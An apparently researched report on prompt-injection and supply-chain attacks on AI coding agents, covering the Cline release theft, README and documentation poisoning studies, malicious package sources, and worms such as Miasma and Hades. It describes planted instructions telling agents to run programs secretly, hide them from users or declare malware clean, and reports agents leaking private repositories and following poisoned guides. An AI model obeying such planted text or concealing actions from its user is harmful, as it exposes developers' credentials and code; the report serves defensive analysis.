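The most dependable single change was to stop the nightly release from using the cache. The attacker could still have run commands on the bot's machine and stolen the Anthropic key, but nothing he put in the cache would have reached the machine with the publishing tokens. This defence works whether or not Claude obeys a planted instruction. Cline's ordinary release workflow already ran without the cache, and doing the same for the nightly release would have added a few minutes to each build.

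Separate tokens for nightly test builds would have limited the damage, though they would not have prevented the theft. On npm, Cline would have had to publish those builds as a separate package. A thief could then have attacked people who install nightly builds, but could not have published version 2.3.0.

Another option is *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts a release because it comes from the project's own workflow, so the project doesn't need a long-lived token. Likhith says that Cline's earlier releases already worked this way, while Rizwan lists it among the changes made after the attack. Both can be right, because Rizwan says Cline now uses it "exclusively". If Cline had adopted trusted publishing but left an old token valid, someone who held that token could still have published a release. Removing all long-lived tokens would have blocked the release of 17 February, but an attacker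 whose code was running inside the nightly workflow might still have been able to publish from there.

Cline could also have answered Khan. Once the company decided to remove the bot, it did so in half an hour, and doing this at any time before 28 January would have prevented the attack. After the theft, deleting the right npm token on 9 February, or checking again after the warning on 10 February, would have prevented the release.

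### Other projects with the same weakness

Nine months before the Cline release, researchers had shown that an issue could make a developer's assistant act against his interests. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with all the repositories its user can access. The researchers created a user with several private repositories and one public one, which contained a simple Pacman game. They then filed an issue on the public repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained in the issue that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for information about him to be gathered from his other repositories.

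When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read his private repositories and put what it found into a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of his private projects, his plan to move to South America and his salary. This was a demonstration on invented data, and the attack depended on a person asking about the issues. The test used Claude Desktop, which, like Cursor, asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

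Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the leak between repositories by patching its server, because each call the agent made was legitimate. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, using a product that it sells. That rule would have stopped the leak, but it would not have protected Cline, because the bot and the release workflow belonged to the same repository.

The danger of bots like Cline's was already known when Khan published. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* had described the same setup in build pipelines, where an AI agent with powerful tools reads strangers' text, and had called the setting that Cline changed "extremely dangerous". His company, Aikido Security, found the weakness in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, an issue about a broken login button led the model to write those credentials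 into the issue's text. Google fixed the problem within four days. Daelman says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but he doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws.

RyotaK found that Anthropic, like Cline, let any GitHub user trigger Claude in its own repositories, and did the same in the example workflow it offered to other developers. Anthropic described the setting as risky in its documentation, but wrote in a comment in the example that it was required for handling strangers' issues. Many projects inherited the weakness from this example, according to RyotaK, though nobody has said whether Cline was one of them.

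The hole in Anthropic's default restriction could have done far more damage than the attack on Cline. The repository for Claude Code Action was running a vulnerable workflow, so an attacker could have altered the software that every other project's bot depended on. RyotaK reported the hole on 12 January, and there is no sign that anyone else used it. Anthropic paid him $4,800 in all, and between February and April it fixed related problems and the ways he found around its fixes.

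Outsiders have also tried injections on other projects. Microsoft began its research after it saw planted instructions in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. Some were in comments that GitHub doesn't display but that a model reads. In a fork of a large documentation project, instructions disguised as a feature request led a bot to add hidden code to a page and propose the change. If somebody had accepted it, the code would have stolen the login sessions of the page's visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to practise, and it names no victim.

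In the last week of February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, attacked seven GitHub repositories. InfoQ (2026) reports that it ran its own code in five. The campaign is easy to confuse with these cases because it also involved AI and GitHub workflows, but here the AI was the attacker. According to Bastion's *HackerBot-Claw and the Rise of AI Agent Supply Chain Attacks*, the common weakness was workflows that ran outsiders' code with too many permissions, a problem that predates AI agents. Bastion also reports that one attack used prompt injection and failed because Claude recognised the attempt and refused. Claude Opus 4.5 had complied every time in Khan's tests, so neither result is strong evidence of how Claude would respond to a different title.

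Researchers have continued to find ways to attack these bots. SecurityWeek describes demonstrations that used GitHub titles and comments to extract credentials from Anthropic's security-review tool and Google's Gemini CLI Action. Anthropic's fixes after RyotaK's report included making Claude Code Action ignore text edited after the bot was triggered, so that an attacker couldn't change an issue once a trusted person had approved it. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports that a later version could take the wrong cut-off time from a less trusted user's action, so text written after the approval could still reach Claude. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity.

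## How do READMEs and documentation lead coding agents to malicious packages?

A planted installation step in a README looks like part of the coding agent's job, because READMEs normally contain such steps. An instruction to install a package was odd in the issue title that someone tried on Cline's bot, and the museum's line about lemon cake had nothing to do with the visitor's question.

As in the attack on Cline, the package can then run its own code while it installs. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, argue that people have tolerated this risk partly because a developer glances at a command before pressing Enter and may notice a misspelt name or a strange web address. An agent reads the file and runs the command itself, often without asking, so nobody checks the command first. It is unclear how much this check helped. Bagmar and Saraf did not compare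 agents with human developers, and they cite research suggesting that people miss many of these attacks too.

The planted step can be a command that copies private files to the attacker's server. It can also be an install instruction that names a fake package or adds a package source the attacker controls. Or the project can stop with an error message whose suggested fix runs the attacker's code. The results below all come from researchers' own test machines, so they don't establish whether attackers have done the same to real developers.

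### A setup step that sends files away

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks succeeded up to 85 percent of the time against one agent running on one model. Help Net Security covered the result under the title *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, but anyone who opened the file could read the instructions.

Kao and colleagues collected 500 READMEs from GitHub projects, 100 for each of five programming languages. They added a step to the setup or requirements section of each that would send a file of personal data elsewhere, and two other annotators checked that the addition looked plausible. They gave the altered READMEs to Anthropic's computer-use agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could use a terminal, files and the network. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server.

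Direct commands worked best, succeeding about 84 percent of the time according to Help Net Security. The agent tended to treat a step phrased as a suggestion as optional and skip it. The programming language and the step's position in the file made little difference.

Uploading a file or copying it to a server usually worked, while emailing it worked only once or twice in seven trials. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to be more careful with email than with file transfers. With seven trials for each combination of action and location, the large gap is believable, but the smaller differences could easily be chance.

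The researchers also moved the instruction out of the README and into files that it linked to. The attack succeeded more often at first, then less often at four or five links from the README. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 91 percent at two links, which is inconsistent with the summary figure of "up to 85 percent". Kao and colleagues think the later drop shows that agents grew more cautious, though an agent might also lose track of what it was doing after five links. They recommend that agents follow at most one level of links, but their trials give little support for this limit, because an upload instruction one link away worked in all seven attempts.

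Kao and colleagues tested other models only in a simulation, where a trial counted as a success if the model called a function that would have leaked data. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Gemini model and an open model from OpenAI did so in 46 to 79 percent of trials. Those rates measure how often the models attempted a leak, so they aren't comparable to the 85 percent for Sonnet 3.7. Kao and colleagues could not test Cursor or GitHub Copilot. An earlier study, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), tested both with 314 attack texts and got them to run malicious commands up to 84 percent of the time. Sonnet 3.7 is several versions behind the models in the other tests described here, so the 85 percent is a poor estimate of what a current agent would do.

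None of the human readers identified a planted instruction, but they weren't asked to look for one. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people at a European university, most of them graduate students with technical backgrounds, to review three READMEs each and point out sentences that needed clarifying or removing. The researchers didn't mention security because they wanted to know what an ordinary documentation review would catch. In just over half of the reviews, the participant noticed nothing unusual, and in another 40 percent they complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing. A planted step can evidently survive such a review, but the study doesn't show whether it would get past a security engineer or a developer about to run the command.

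GPT-4o did much better when the researchers asked it whether a README was safe. It flagged 90 percent of the files with a planted step and none of the unaltered ones, but only 30 percent when the step was in a linked file. So a model can often recognise a bad instruction if asked to look for one, but an agent in the middle of an installation hasn't been asked to.

### A false package in a shared library of documentation

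Agents also read documentation from outside the project. Context Hub, an open-source tool introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, gives agents guides to *APIs*, the interfaces through which one program uses another's services. Volunteers submit the guides, Context Hub's maintainers approve them, and agents fetch them through an MCP server.

In March 2026 Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if a poisoned guide got in. He develops LAP, a competing tool that uses no guides from volunteers, and he published the test on LAP's blog as *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He disclosed his connection to LAP and printed his counts in full, so readers can check some of his conclusions against them.

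Shmueli wrote two guides, one for Plaid, a service that connects apps to bank accounts, and another for the payment company Stripe. In each guide, he added a nonexistent package to the installation commands and code examples. He also told the agent to record the package as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it works on a project. He served the guides from his own disk and never uploaded them to the public library.

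He then asked Claude Code to build a small project from each guide, 40 times per model. He identifies the models only as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from Anthropic's smallest to its largest, and does not give their version numbers.

| Guide and model | Wrote the false package into the project | Changed CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid, Haiku | 40 of 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Plaid, Sonnet | 21 | 23 | 19 |
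| Plaid, Opus | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Stripe, Haiku | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Stripe, Sonnet | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Stripe, Opus | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku wrote the false package into the project every time and never mentioned it. In 40 runs on the Plaid guide, Sonnet wrote the package into the project in 21 and warned the user in 19. Shmueli reports that some sessions contained both the package and a warning. Sonnet also added the package to CLAUDE.md as a standing requirement of the project in 23 runs. Since 23 and 19 add up to 42, at least two of the 40 runs contained both a warning and the CLAUDE.md change.

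An agent's warning appears only in its reply, so the package stays in the project's requirements file unless the developer reads the warning and deletes the line. If the developer misses it, by skimming the reply or leaving the agent to work alone, the project will try to fetch the package the next time anyone installs its requirements. If an attacker has registered the name by then, the attacker's code will run. A model can also resist without giving a warning, as Opus did in ten runs on the Plaid guide.

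Opus never added the false package to the project's code or its list of requirements. On the Stripe guide, though, it changed CLAUDE.md in 15 of 40 runs, recording the package as a dependency that it had not itself installed. The fewest changes came at the lowest effort setting. These edits are worrying because they move text from a stranger's guide into a file that Claude Code treats as the project's own rules and that developers normally share with everyone who works on the project.

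Shmueli's runs prove only the first half of this spread from one developer to the next, though he marks it as "PROVEN". He reset the project after each run, and he reports no test in which a second session read the altered file and installed the package.

Two features of the test probably raised the numbers. The agent had standing instructions to always consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps in the documentation, so the user had more or less endorsed the guide in advance. The test also skipped the step where a maintainer would have had to approve the guide. Shmueli found that documentation changes were accepted within hours while three security fixes waited without a review, so approval may not have been much of an obstacle, but he didn't try to get the guide approved.

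### The right name from the wrong source

An attacker can give a malicious package the name of a familiar one. Python's installer, pip, normally downloads from the public registry PyPI, but an extra option in the command makes it check a second source too. Companies routinely use this option for their in-house packages. If both sources offer a package, pip installs the one with the higher version number, so an attacker who controls the second source can give the fake a very high version number and pip will choose it.

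In June 2026 Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of model and *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and controls when it may use them. They told each agent, without mentioning security, that the user had just copied a project and wanted it set up. They counted a run as a catch only if the agent avoided or flagged the attack before installing anything. The table shows the number of catches for false names and for four versions of the extra source.

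| Harness and model | Real name with altered punctuation or spelling (30 runs) | Company source with one poisoned package (10) | Source on the user's own machine (10) | Source on an outside website (10) | Source tucked into the requirements file (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
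| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents caught plain misspellings of package names in 268 of 270 runs. Real names with only the hyphen missing were harder to catch, and Cursor installed them in 28 of 30 runs. The agents were worse at judging package sources, and most combinations accepted most of them. Bagmar and Saraf guess that models have read many security notices about misspelt packages and few about the extra-source option, which is harmless nearly everywhere it appears. That sounds right, but they did not test it.

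Some of these scores need careful interpretation. The researchers acknowledge that an extra source on the user's own machine could well be a legitimate development server, so installing from it isn't obviously a mistake. They also note that a model sometimes avoided the poisoned company source without suspecting it, because it split the installation into several commands to prevent version conflicts.

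The last column covers a borderline case of prompt injection, because the harmful line is in a file that pip reads and the agent only types the usual command. A person who typed that command would get the same malicious package. The agent fails either by not opening the file to check it or by reading the line without finding it suspicious.

In the runs with a source on the user's own machine, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It found that the package searched the user's settings for passwords and keys and sent them off, so it refused to continue. In a failed run on the same project, Sonnet 4.6 did not inspect the package and reported that the setup was complete.

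Sonnet could have found the problem. In a follow-up test, it installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review of what it had installed, it identified the package every time. Sonnet's warnings about Context Hub had left the developer time to delete a line, but this warning came too late because the malicious code had already run. Agents often gave late warnings about false names too. Across the nine combinations, they tried to install a false name 91 times and flagged it afterwards in 68 of those cases.

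Bagmar and Saraf repeated part of the test in JavaScript and Rust with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the models had much the same trouble with sources. The only refusals before installation came from Opus in the JavaScript test, when the source was on an outside website.

### Names that models make up

Sometimes the false name comes from the model itself, because language models invent plausible names for software that doesn't exist. An attacker can find out which names they tend to invent, register them and wait. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this HalluSquatting. Most prompt injections need a channel to the victim, such as an email or a comment, as SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* points out. In HalluSquatting, the agent fetches the attacker's material without the attacker sending it anything.

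*Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026), by Hyrax, a company that sells code review, reports that researchers found models invented names in up to 85 percent of trials when a user asked for a copy of a repository, and in up to 100 percent when a user asked for a *skill*, a bundle of instructions that teaches an agent a new task. Different models often invented the same name, so registering one name could catch users of several products. Secondary accounts disagree on what the 85 percent figure measures. *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* (Callahan, 2026) describes it instead as the rate at which models agree with one another.

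These rates are maximums for particular kinds of request. In a small control by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used a well-known package without naming it in the documentation, and all seven models they tested worked out the correct name in every run. This is compatible with the earlier rates because a repository's address also includes its owner's name, which gives a model more to get wrong than the name of a famous package does.

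Callahan also reports, crediting Aikido Security, that one invented package name had spread to 237 repositories by January 2026 through AI-written skills. The name does harm only if somebody registers it and publishes a malicious package under it. Such a package would be ordinary malware rather than a planted instruction, such as text in a skill that the agent obeys.

### An error message with a suggested repair

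Programmers often do what error messages recommend, and coding agents do the same. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) exploited this habit to attack Claude Code. They work for 0DIN, which eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* identifies as a team at Mozilla.

In their demonstration, published on 25 June 2026, a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. Claude Code installs the requirements and tries the program, which stops with an error message that it must be initialised first, along with the command to do so. Claude Code runs the command, which starts a script that looks up a DNS text record and executes its contents. The record contains a command that gives the attackers control of the machine, with all the developer's access. The developer sees two lines of routine setup messages.

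The repository contained a script that fetched unknown text from the internet and ran it, and a reviewer who read that script would have good reason to object. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in claiming that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. They stress that the repository contained no malicious code, and the final command was indeed not in it. A reviewer could not know what the record will contain next week, because the attacker can change it at any time without touching the repository.

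A developer following the setup notes by hand would have run the same command, so the demonstration is weak evidence that agents are easier to fool than people. Hall and Engelbrecht also don't report the model version or the number of attempts.

Bagmar and Saraf got the opposite result from their own staged error. Their project stopped with a message suggesting the installation of an unrelated package, and each of the nine combinations refused to install it in all ten runs. The documentation probably explains the difference. Their package appeared nowhere in the README or the list of requirements, and several agents gave that as their reason for distrusting it. In the 0DIN project, the setup notes already included the command given in the error message, so the error looked like a reminder of a step that Claude Code had missed. An attacker who writes the whole repository can make the error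 and the documentation agree.

### A security review that runs the attacker's program

When a careful developer asks an agent to inspect an unfamiliar project before using it, attackers can exploit the inspection itself. The AI Now Institute, which opposes the current rush to use AI agents for cyber defence, showed this in mid-2026 with an attack it called Friendly Fire.

The researchers added a short note to the README in a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, recommending a script that checks for security problems. The script refers to three well-known checking tools, but it also starts a malicious program. Claude Code often examines a program before running it, so they added the source code of a harmless security checker with the same name as the malicious program, and copied pieces of the source code's text into the malicious program so the two would appear to match.

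The researchers then asked the agents to test the library's security. Claude Code and Codex were running in modes where an automatic check approves commands it judges safe and refers the rest to a person. The agents read the README, examined the script and its program, decided that they were safe and useful for the review, and ran them without anyone having to approve it. The attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the researchers had designed it, and without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AI Now reports repeating it "numerous times, with success" but gives no rate, so the report may omit occasional refusals.

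In some runs the models noticed a problem but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 observed that the program and its supposed source code weren't part of the official version of geopy, and Opus 4.8 observed that the program didn't match the source code. This is worse than Sonnet's half-hearted warnings about Context Hub, because the user had asked for a security review, and such a review should catch the mismatch Opus found.

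AI Now informed both companies, although their disclosure policies did not cover the attack. It believes that no change to the models can fix the weakness, and advises against letting any agent that can run code read material from strangers. That advice would rule out using a coding agent to set up a stranger's project, which is one of the things people most want from these agents.

### Does the model or the harness decide?

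In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City tested an attack called Ghostcommit, keeping the attack the same while swapping other parts of the setup. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attacker puts instructions in a picture and refers to it from AGENTS.md, a file that gives instructions to other coding agents much as CLAUDE.md does to Claude Code. The attacker proposes both files as an addition to a project. Days after the project accepts them, a developer asks an agent for a routine feature. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the picture, and follows the instructions to copy the project's file of passwords into the new code as a long list of numbers. Anyone who can read the code can turn the numbers back into passwords.

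The group tried eleven combinations of harness and model. Hyrax reports that Cursor leaked the passwords with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Composer-2, and that Google's Antigravity leaked them with Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Code refused with Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* concludes that the attack's success depends almost entirely on the tool. Hyrax goes further and says the vulnerability lies outside the model.

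One of the eleven combinations doesn't fit the conclusion that the harness alone decides the outcome. Under Antigravity, the other models leaked the passwords, but Opus wrote them into the code, then recognised the trick and deleted them before finishing. Hyrax also reports a single verdict for each combination and doesn't give the number of trials.

Bagmar and Saraf have firmer evidence that the harness matters, because they ran the same model on identical files in two harnesses and counted how often it caught the attack. Neither harness was safer in every test. With a source on the user's own machine, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and, in a larger repeat, 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With a source on an outside website, Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI.

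The researchers attribute the first result to a pause that Claude Code inserts before running a command, and the second to security advice in Copilot's built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them from the other differences between the products. The researchers also ran Claude Code without a person present to approve commands, so human judgement can't explain any effect the pause had.

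The choice of model also affects how often these attacks work. Shmueli used Claude Code for every run, and on the same Plaid guide Haiku wrote the false package 40 times, Sonnet 21 times and Opus never. Bagmar and Saraf, also using Claude Code, tested a source placed in the requirements file. Opus 4.8 caught all ten, Sonnet 4.6 caught three and Haiku 4.5 caught none. Better models did much better in both tests, but the pattern was less consistent for altered names, where Haiku did slightly better than Sonnet.

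Claude Code with Opus 4.8 did best in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, catching every false name and every untrusted source. Yet AI Now got the same combination to run a planted program during a security review. The settings differed, and AI Now put much more work into disguising its attack, including a decoy to fool the same inspection that had protected Opus in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. A good score against one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will withstand the next attacker, who can study its checks and prepare for them.

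The newest models tested in these studies are Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover models released after early July 2026.

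## Have malicious packages and repositories hijacked coding agents outside the laboratory?

Coding agents have been involved in several real attacks since mid-2025, but most of those attacks did not depend on manipulating a model. In some, malware already running on the developer's machine started the agent. In others, the attacker changed a settings file so that the agent's software would run a command automatically. The best documented case of planted text causing harm through a coding agent is still the Cline release, in which an issue title probably led Claude to install an attacker's package.

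The defences that could help depend on whether the attacker had to manipulate a model. Training a model to distrust planted instructions does not stop a command that the surrounding software runs without the model's involvement. It also does little when malware starts the agent and supplies the request, because the request reaches the model as if the user had typed it.

### Amazon Q and Nx: malware that gives the agent its task

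In July 2025, somebody added a prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it to users in version 1.84.0. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the added code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

The attacker altered the extension itself, adding code that was supposed to start Amazon's agent with the prompt as its task. This was product tampering rather than indirect injection, because the agent would not have come across the prompt while reading somebody's project.

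A month later, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript projects, on npm. Their installation script stole access tokens and keys, then checked whether the machine had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it did, the script started the agent with permission checks switched off and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware put what it collected into public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts.

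The script could have searched the disk without an agent, and using one gave the attacker no access that the malware didn't already have. A plain-English request may be harder for security software to recognise than a search routine, which would explain the choice.

The Nx attacker had obtained the publishing token through the title of a pull request. Nx's workflow inserted the title directly into a shell command, so the shell executed part of it. Unlike the similar attack on Cline, this did not require a model to read the title.

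### How Miasma starts itself

Miasma is a worm, a program that uses each victim's access to infect others. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* describes it as a rebranded version of Mini Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm whose code a group called TeamPCP released in May 2026. Researchers disclosed Miasma on 1 June, after it had infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. It collects passwords, keys and tokens, and uses the tokens to alter any project the victim can change.

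On 3 June the Miasma worm began altering source code on GitHub as well as packages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reconstructs one burst in which the worm changed five of one developer's repositories within 49 seconds. The worm labelled the change a dependency update, but the change added a 4.3-megabyte malicious program and five ways to start it, one each for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the project's test command.

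Four of these don't involve persuading a model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both support *hooks*, settings that make the software run a command when a specified event occurs, and the worm used the hook that runs when a session begins. VS Code has a similar setting that runs a command when a folder is opened. The test command ran the malicious program instead of any tests.

For Cursor, the worm added a file of project rules in English that told the agent to run the program and claimed that the project's setup required it. Cursor puts such rules into the model's context, so this part of the attack did depend on a model reading an instruction and acting on it. The wording resembles the false setup steps that researchers have planted in READMEs. SafeDep calls the file a prompt injection, as does Kurmi (2026) in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity.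 Neither reports a Cursor agent that obeyed it, so although the worm had real victims, the Cursor file counts only as an instruction planted in the wild.

SafeDep initially wrote that opening an infected folder in VS Code or Claude Code would run the program with no further interaction. Three days after the attack, SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* added that in most cases the command runs only after a one-time question about whether to trust the folder. Developers tend to accept without reading, so in those cases the attack works by fooling a person.

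The same follow-up found that the worm also used the settings of Composer and Bundler, non-AI tools that install packages for PHP and Ruby. The attacker seems to have wanted any tool that can run a command automatically, which coding agents can now do too.

SafeDep found the hooks in 123 repositories and considered this a minimum, because GitHub's code search covers only part of the site. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, a scan on 11 June still found the malicious program in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts. Nobody has published the number of developers who opened an infected repository. The thefts are well documented, since two of the attackers' accounts held more than 400 public repositories for stolen credentials. But the stolen data can't be used to tell which trigger started the program, so the share of victims infected through a coding agent is unknown.

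### What happened to Microsoft's repositories

GitHub disabled more than 70 of Microsoft's repositories, and news reports have often given that figure as the number that Miasma infected. One example is the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

Kurmi traces the incident to one malicious commit, or saved set of changes, in Azure/durabletask, a Microsoft project for coordinating long-running tasks. The commit, made from a contributor's account on 5 June but falsely dated March 2020, added the worm's program and four triggers, including the Cursor rules. An attacker had used the same account in May, when malicious versions of the project's Python package appeared on PyPI. Hours after the commit, GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations in 105 seconds.

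SafeDep's published findings name only two infected Microsoft repositories, Azure/durabletask and a sample project for fine-tuning language models. OpenSourceMalware argued that GitHub had closed projects by organisation and ownership rather than by infection, because the closures ranged widely and included documentation for Windows drivers. It also called the link to Miasma circumstantial, but it wrote this before anyone could look inside the disabled repositories. Kurmi's analysis of the commit shows that durabletask was infected, but not that the other 72 were.

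Microsoft has said little about the incident. A spokesperson confirmed that the company took the repositories offline to investigate potentially malicious content, but it had released no technical details when Techzine published *Microsoft investigates malware in GitHub repos*. In a later statement, quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, Microsoft said that all the repositories were back after a review and that it had notified a small number of customers who may have downloaded content from them.

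The most visible damage came from the closures. Other companies' GitHub workflows use one of the disabled projects, functions-action, to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud. Those workflows stopped working, and Microsoft advised customers to deploy by other means.

### An instruction to keep quiet

Some versions of the malware also alter the agents on a machine they have already infected. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes a module of Mini Shai-Hulud that searches the developer's home directory for the settings of AI coding tools. The module adds a hook that restarts the malware at every session and leaves existing hooks intact, so nothing appears to break. The security company Dataminr counts 15 targeted tools, including Amazon Q, in what appears to be Miasma's published code.

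Some tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Windsurf, take standing instructions as text. In these instructions, the malware writes a request for the model to run the program in the background and not mention it to the user. This is clearly a prompt injection, and the request for secrecy is meant to stop the agent from warning the developer.

The malware must already be running with the developer's permissions before it can edit these files, so the planted text serves to help the attacker regain access after a partial clean-up. Tenable writes as though models will follow the planted text, but reports no test of this and no victim whose agent did so. The experiments with READMEs and documentation give reason to doubt it, since some models followed nearly every planted step and others followed almost none.

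By July, poisoning AI tools was one of several functions of malware found in four npm packages used for describing programming interfaces, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026). The code contains the name Miasma several times, but OX Security, one of the firms that analysed it, says that it is different malware and doesn't attribute it to the same group. The malware runs as soon as a program loads an infected package, with or without an agent. The attacker added code to the project, and the project's own release workflow published it, so trusted publishing, which Cline now relies on, gave no protection.

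### A post-mortem that blames prompt injection

One victim says that a package took over its agent through planted text. CodingEagles (2026), in *Post-mortem: a malicious npm package hijacked our AI coding agent*, describes finding malicious code at the end of a configuration file, then in similar files across more than eight projects. The team traced the code to tailwind-animator, an npm package that posed as a web animation helper. It attributes the package to PolinRider, a campaign linked to North Korea that has reportedly infected more than 1,900 GitHub repositories.

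By its account, the coding agent read the package's source code, found instructions there and followed them, copying the malicious code into every project it could reach. The evidence for the infection is detailed, but there is much weaker evidence that the agent was following instructions in the package.

The team's first clue was garbled output in an agent session that mentioned two batch files from unrelated projects. The team calls such output a known symptom of prompt injection. But it also reports that the malware wrote nearly identical file names into the projects' .gitignore files, which list what version control should skip, so an agent would have come across them just by reading an infected project.

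The post also relies on two unusual numbers that appeared in transcripts of the agent's sessions. CodingEagles says they prove that the malware ran and how many times. But the same numbers are on CodingEagles' own list of strings to search for in infected files. If they are part of the malicious code, they would appear in a transcript whenever the agent displayed that code, even if the code never ran.

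The infection didn't need an agent to spread either. According to the post, the package's code runs during every build with full access to the file system, and on Windows it installs a script that rewrites the developer's latest commit. Code with that access can also edit configuration files in neighbouring projects. It could have added the import line to those files itself, although CodingEagles argues that the agent had to add it first because the code in them could not otherwise reach the disk. The post doesn't report whether projects that the agent never opened were also infected, which would help to settle the question.

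The post prints fragments of the malicious code but never quotes the planted instruction, which would settle the matter. Transcripts showing the agent reading an instruction and then editing the files would be nearly as good. The team understandably deleted 1.7 gigabytes of transcripts during the clean-up, but this removed the best evidence for the post's main claim.

The post documents ordinary malware in projects where a developer also used an agent, though injection remains possible. The agent's only clearly reported action was to flag the malicious code. CodingEagles recommends standing instructions that tell the agent to distrust package files, and permissions that stop it from editing configuration files. Neither would stop malware from editing the configuration files directly.

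### Packages that try to fool AI scanners

Security companies check new packages automatically, and some of their scanners use a language model to detect malicious code. These scanners have to read text written by an attacker, much as a support bot has to read a customer's ticket.

In June 2026, Hades, a variant of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, took advantage of this. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security company Socket first found it in 19 Python packages, aimed at people who write software for biology. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* later reported 143 packages in the wider campaign, across npm and PyPI.

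Researchers have described two kinds of text in these files. StepSecurity's researchers, quoted in *Hades: The malware that lies to AI security agents*, found a passage with instructions for the model to ignore the code below it and report the package as verified and clean. This is a plain indirect injection in which the security company is the user.

Tenable found a comment full of requests for help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The comment has no effect on the computer, but the attacker hopes that a model's safety training will make it refuse to discuss the file, so that it never analyses the malware. This doesn't fit the usual definition of injection well, because the model isn't obeying the attacker, but the attack still depends on how a model reacts to planted text.

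When a model refuses to analyse a package, the malware still gets through if the scanner passes anything the model has not called malicious. If the scanner instead holds the package for another check, the strange comment has only drawn attention to it. The security company Zscaler recommends that scanners always escalate a file that a model refuses to analyse.

None of the researchers names a scanner that approved one of these packages. The closest thing to a test came from an X user who asked Anthropic's Fable model to check the file and got a message that the chat had been paused. Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots by injecting text* calls this unscientific, but raises the concern that a developer who asks about a package might be told it is safe. A paused chat doesn't support that concern, because it gives no verdict. StepSecurity's passage could produce a false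 all-clear, but no one has published a test of it.

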